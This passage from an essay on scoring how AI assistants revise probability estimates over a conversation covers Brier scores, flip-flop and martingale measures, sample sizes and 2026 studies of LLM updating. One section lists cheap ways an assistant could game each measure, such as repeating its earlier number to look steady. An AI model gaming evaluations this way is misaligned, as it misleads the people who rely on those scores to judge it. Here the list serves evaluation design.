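| Second reply | 15% | 10% | 55% | 20% | 25% |

The stream in the last column falls by 45 points. When there are too many possible answers to list, the evaluator can track the first answer and the correct answer separately and report how often the model's preferred answer changed.

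Adding options to the list during the conversation can also distort the estimates. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play Twenty Questions about animals. There are too many animals to list, so after each question they dropped some candidates, added others and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%. An animal's probability can then fall just because another animal was added. Including an "other" option from the start would avoid most of this distortion.

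### Three streams side by side

A constant estimate is a useful comparison because it is steady and takes no skill. Stream C in the table is a constant estimate, added to the two streams from the workshop. The costs are based on £600 for a late delivery without a backup and £30 for each change of plan after the first order. Apart from the £30, cancelled orders are refunded.

| | A: 40, 70, 45, 65% | B: 40, 50, 60, 65% | C: 40% throughout |
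|--|--|--|--|
| Mean Brier score if on time | 0.219 | 0.223 | 0.360 |
| Mean Brier score if late | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.160 |
| Flip-Flop Index | 22.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Successive revisions | Opposite directions | Same direction | None |
| Movement beyond the reduction in uncertainty | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Cost with a £200 backup | £260 | £200 | £200 |
| Cost with a £270 backup, if on time | £90 | £30 | £270 |
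| Cost with a £270 backup, if late | £690 | £630 | £270 |

A has the best Brier score and C the worst if the hubs arrive on time, and the order reverses if they are late. Over many deliveries with the same three streams, B would beat C if just over half of them arrived on time, and A would beat B only if more than 82.5% did. Measuring calibration separately at each turn, as ECE at turn T does, also requires many deliveries.

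The Flip-Flop Index can't distinguish B, which rose by 25 points, from C, which stayed the same after every message. Excess movement ranks C first because it also doesn't penalise an estimate for staying the same. The cost of following each one depends on the price of a backup. At £200, following B costs the same as following C. At £270, following B costs much less if the hubs arrive on time and much more if they don't.

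None of these measures accounts for what the messages said. Suppose both users pasted in the supplier's email after the first estimate, and it justified 65%. The correct stream would be 40%, 65%, 65%, 65%. The average squared distance from it is 0.011 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.047 for C, so B is closest. If B's user had instead provided no evidence, the correct stream would be 40% throughout. C would match it exactly, and B's average squared distance would be 0.028. Because the same four estimates can be the best response to one conversation and a poor response to another, the evaluator has to control the messages.

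It also helps to measure the size of revisions separately from their pattern. Fowler, Jensen and colleagues argue in *Measuring the quality of updating high resolution time-lagged ensemble probability forecasts* that an index combining the two hides what each contributes. They look for revisions that are both large and random, and regard large revisions in a consistent direction as usually a proper response to recent information. That is too generous, because slow updating produces the same pattern. In a scripted conversation, the evaluator can distinguish slow updating from a proper response by checking whether the estimate keeps moving in the same direction after the evidence stops.

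### How a poor assistant could score well

Every measure has a cheap route to a good score, so each one needs a partner:

| Measure | Cheap way to score well | What would expose it |
|--|--|--|
| Calibration at each turn | Always state the base rate | Brier score compared with the base rate |
| Brier score | Copy a market price | Comparison with that price |
| Correlation between revisions | Never revise, or add unrelated random steps | Response to informative messages |
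| Excess movement | Over-react to some messages and under-react to others | Separate results for each kind of message |
| Flip-Flop Index | Never revise, or move slowly in one direction | Correlation between revisions |
| Response to placebos | Ignore every message | Response to informative messages |
| Cost of decisions | Do well at one threshold only | Results for a range of thresholds |

The Brier score is the hardest measure to exploit because it rewards honest estimates. It can't show why a forecast was wrong, but the other measures help explain that.

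Steadiness becomes much less informative once developers train for it. An assistant can see its earlier estimate in the conversation, so the easiest way to lower its Flip-Flop Index is to repeat that number. Repeating it would hide the assistant's reactions to pushback without improving its first estimate. An assistant that never revises would also get a perfect Martingale Score of zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues suggest testing the Martingale Score further by training models to improve it. If the Brier score improved too, that would be evidence that the Martingale Score tracks something useful. The experiment is sensible because the Brier score is not part of the training target. A developer who wants to train for steadiness directly could choose a narrower target, penalising only the revisions that follow placebos and rewarding accuracy after real evidence.

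### What steadiness costs in demand planning

Retailers and manufacturers benefit from steady sales forecasts because when a forecast changes, they may have to revise their supply plans, which can leave them with excess stock or force them to rush production. *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) notes that a company can avoid these costs by not updating its forecasts, but then loses the accuracy that updates would bring.

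*Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* measures this trade-off. In training, a neural network forecasts the same future period from two successive starting dates, and adjusts itself to minimise

(1 − λ) × forecast error + λ × difference between the two forecasts

A higher λ puts more weight on steadiness. The researchers tested the method on 48,000 monthly series from business, economics and demography, and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products. They measured error with a score that works like the Brier score but for quantities.

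| Increase in error | Reduction in instability, monthly series | Reduction in instability, Walmart sales |
|--|--|--|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 2.5% | 45% | 78% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first small reduction in instability therefore adds little error, and each further reduction adds more than the last. Never updating the first forecast removes all instability, but it raised the error by 29.2% on the monthly series and by only 4.3% on the Walmart data, where newer information added little. A conversation in which one email can settle the matter is probably more like the monthly series, and a penalty on large revisions would do the most harm when that email arrives.

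These results weaken the case against training for steadiness. A small penalty for unsteadiness did little harm to accuracy, and the researchers cite earlier work in which such a penalty improved it. But the training always combined the penalty with forecast error, measured on thousands of series with known outcomes, so the results don't support rewarding steadiness alone.

Steadier forecasts can also bring only a modest benefit. In the researchers' simulation of a business ordering stock, one forecaster's revisions were three times as large as the other's, but the steadier forecaster raised average profits by only 0.8% to 3.5% under the strategies that used every forecast.

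Neither forecaster in that simulation was sound, though. When both started 4 units too high, the steady one's next two forecasts were 2 too high and then 1 too high, while the other's were 2 too low and then 1 too high. In both cases, anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted the second exactly. The Flip-Flop Index gives the steady forecaster a perfect score of zero, but a test for predictable revisions would flag both.

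Some forecasters steady their forecasts by removing predictable revisions. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses a filter to do this for predictions of who will win a basketball game, updated during the game. The filtered predictions had an average total movement of about 0.25, which is what a sound forecast starting at 50% should have. *MQTransformer* (2020) uses the same theory to compare models of product demand. An evaluator of AI estimates can also use it to judge whether movement is too high or too low for the evidence, instead of always preferring less movement.

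*On Forecast Stability* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "stability". A forecast can change little from one update to the next, or its values for neighbouring days can be close together. Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind in *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*. Training for smoothness reduced day-to-day changes by about 7% and raised error by at most 0.72%. Smoothing the finished forecasts cut the changes by nearly half but raised error by about 2%. The trade-off looks similar, but these figures don't measure revisions, because forecasts for Monday and Tuesday are about different events.

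### How many conversations

A single conversation is almost never enough to test a stream of estimates. Fowler and colleagues looked at snowfall forecasts for one day in January 2016, updated hourly from 13 hours ahead. In one area, successive revisions had a correlation of 0.30, which was not statistically significant, but a runs test on the same series found a trend (p = 0.036). A runs test counts unbroken runs of rises or falls, so + + − − − + has three runs. Too few runs suggest a trend. The test needs at least two runs, so it can't be used on stream B.

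The number of conversations depends on the measure. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect,

claims needed ≈ (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ size of effect)²

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect an average shift of 2 points after a placebo. If the random noise in each estimate has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and 63 claims are enough. But some claims will react to placebos more than others. If those reactions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation of the difference rises to 11.5 points and the test needs about 260 claims.

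Repeating each conversation helps less than adding new claims. Running every continuation ten times instead of once reduces the number of claims needed from about 260 to 200, but increases the total number of runs almost eightfold. A few repeats are still necessary to measure the noise.

Testing calibration takes more data than testing whether revisions are correlated. An evaluator needs about 320 claims given 70% at the third turn to measure, within 5 points, how often such claims come true, and about 320 more for each other combination of confidence level and turn. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between successive revisions takes about 200 pairs of revisions, or 100 streams of four estimates.

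These figures assume the claims are independent. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* notes that testing for excess movement is straightforward with separate basketball games but harder with demand forecasts, which depend heavily on one another.

### Evaluations from 2026

The 2026 evaluations that score estimates turn by turn have mixed results. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now well behind the best models. On the coin task, the models' estimates usually moved in the right direction over 100 flips. The smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger models often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Smaller models also gave noticeably different estimates when they received the flips one message at a time instead of all at once.

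A model could also work out the hidden facts without using them well. In another task, models saw a person's film ratings and had to classify the person as one of four types of viewer. Larger models were better at this, but they still had trouble using the viewer's type to predict accurately how the person would rate another film. Similarly, the workshop owner's assistant might correctly conclude that the supplier is unreliable but leave its delivery estimate too high.

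Filbry and colleagues found that models that reason before answering update their estimates much better. They invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six experiments, and told the models how likely each result was for each protein. Without reasoning, all five models they tested ended up giving the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than a system that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three newer open models came close to the exact answer. On a harder version that can't be solved with a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed with reasoning alone but did well when it could run code.

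These models can therefore do the arithmetic of updating when someone gives them the probabilities. This test doesn't measure the separate skill of judging how much a supplier's promise should change an estimate.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' forecasts of related events were consistent. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and type of check. When they asked about the events in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B was inconsistent in only one of 30 cases. Some of this improvement may come from the models fitting new numbers to old ones, since they could see their previous answers. An evaluator should check consistency both in separate chats and in a single chat.

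Long conversations may need separate testing. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' revisions in games with hidden information to the revisions Bayes' rule would give, and reports that the match gets worse as the games go on. The study measures the match by correlation, which ignores size, so a model that always revised by half the right amount would score perfectly. An evaluator should therefore also report the size of the revisions at each turn.
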